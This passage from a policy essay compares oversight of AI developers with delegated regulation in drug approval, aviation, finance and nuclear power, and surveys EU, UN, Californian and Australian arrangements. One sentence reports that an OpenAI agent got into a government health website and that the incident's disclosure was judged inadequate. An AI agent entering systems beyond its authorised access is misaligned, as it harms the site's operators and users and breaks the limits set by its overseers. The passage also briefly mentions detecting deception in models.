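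It seems right to be strictest about the definitions, because developers' interests can do the most damage there with the least chance of anyone noticing. It is less clear who would pay. Nguyen and colleagues want neutral funding from outside the industry, but governments and foundations have interests too, and whoever writes the definitions would still need to learn from people who have trained frontier models.

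They also propose reserving seats for public-interest organisations and allied governments, and protecting funding for work on matters such as privacy. Some evidence suggests that paying for such participants makes a difference. Many American states fund an office to argue for consumers when a regulator sets electricity prices. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2014) found that regulators in states with such an office allowed utilities lower profits. States that create these offices may differ from others in other ways, but the result fits the theoretical case for hearing from opposed advisers. The offices employ full-time specialists who can read a utility's accounts, so they can do much more than a volunteer with a reserved seat on an AI committee could.

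Limits on an industry's share of seats have weaker support. FINRA's rules require more public governors than industry governors, much as ANSI limits producers' share of a committee, yet criticism of FINRA has continued. Nguyen and colleagues mention a worry about "composition drift", in which public members' interests change over time and the board's interests change with them. A retired developer who holds AI shares could also count as a public member. Limiting seats takes little effort and probably does some good, but only if somebody checks who is in which category.

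### Whether disagreement should be public

INPO keeps its reports secret, on the theory that engineers are more candid if nobody can quote them in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The FDA's committees vote in public. In November 2020 one committee considered aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, and none of its eleven members thought the one favourable trial was good enough as the main evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, on the different ground that it removed a protein from the brain.

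Three committee members resigned. In 2022 Medicare, the American insurance scheme for older people, restricted payment mostly to patients in clinical trials, and the manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024. The committee had no power to stop the approval, but the public could see that the agency had gone against its advice. One case is weak evidence, and other people were criticising the drug at the same time. Still, the Boeing engineer's question about the sensor might have had more effect if somebody outside the company had been able to read it.

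The two approaches can be combined. A company could report near misses in confidence, while a committee publishes its votes and the dissenters' reasons. People inside the companies also need protection if they are to disagree. The Los Angeles Times reported that in October 2026 three researchers said OpenAI had fired them and complained that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work.

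### How AI institutions combine the safeguards

| Institution | Who decides | What experts or auditors do | Protection against conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Up to 60 experts advise and can issue formal warnings | Members must be independent of AI providers and publish their interests |
| UN scientific panel | Nobody, since it has no power to regulate | 40 experts assess the evidence | Members disclose conflicts, and no more than two may share an affiliation or nationality |
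| California's SB 53 | The state enforces commitments that the company wrote | Companies disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Legal protection for whistleblowers |
| White House accord | Each company | An auditor that the company hires | An independent committee of the company's board |
| Australian plan | A new regulator | The national AI Safety Institute advises | Not yet announced |

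The EU panel comes closest to the FDA's committees, but has a stricter rule on conflicts of interest. If it warns that a model below 10²⁵ FLOP is as dangerous as those above, the Commission can bring that model under the heavier duties. Because the panel excludes everyone who works for a provider, it loses some knowledge of how the newest models are built. The AI Act partly makes up for this by letting the Commission demand documents and access to models, so the panel's advice doesn't have to depend on what developers choose to tell it.

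The UN panel's limit on affiliations addresses a problem reported at JTC 21, where seven experts from seven countries turned out to have the same manager. But the panel writes assessments and is not allowed to recommend policies, so its independence has not yet been tested by a decision that cost anyone money.

American states have mostly backed away from requiring audits. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required an independent audit every year. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The remaining disclosure requirement helps outsiders see when a company has used no outside evaluators, but doesn't make it use any.

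The Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI developers, who would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents quickly and publish their safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these duties with what the government calls significant penalties, and the AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The plan followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. The government called the incident unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate.

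Of the arrangements in the table, this one most clearly separates the people with technical knowledge from the people who decide, and it gives the decision to a body with legal force. So far, though, it has only been announced. The government has not published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of which models are covered. Australia has no frontier developer of its own, so the Institute will need either extensive access to foreign companies' models or a lot of trust in their engineers. If the Institute gets neither good access nor good staff, the regulator could end up in the same position as the FAA with MCAS.

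### How far the comparison goes

These four industries are a small sample and were not chosen at random. They are familiar because they are American and well documented and, in Boeing's case, because of a disaster. Successful delegation doesn't prompt inquiries, so the written record makes delegation look worse than it is. But a different choice of cases, such as one that covered the credit-rating agencies at length, could have made it look even worse.

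The evidence is also better for some safeguards than for others. An experiment supports random assignment and independent payment of auditors. The evidence that conflicts of interest affect drug advisers' votes comes from statistical comparisons, which could have missed other differences between members. The case for a regulator with the power to overrule insiders rests mainly on a few histories, though those of Nasdaq's dealers and Peach Bottom agree well.

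AI differs from all four industries in ways that mostly make the problem harder. The Gujarat researchers could send someone back to the same chimney with the same instrument, but nobody has a comparable instrument for deception in a language model. Nguyen and colleagues advise certifying a company's testing and monitoring process, because a certificate for one model at one moment would soon mean little. The FDA normally allows about ten months to review a new drug, while Hassabis proposed up to 30 days for a model. According to Robinson, generations of models are only weeks apart.

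Regulators in these industries could also undo some of their mistakes. Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and it stayed on the ground in the United States for 20 months. Regulators can likewise have a model withdrawn if it runs only on its developer's computers. But once a developer has published a model's weights, no regulator can recall them, so a standard for open models has to be roughly right before release.
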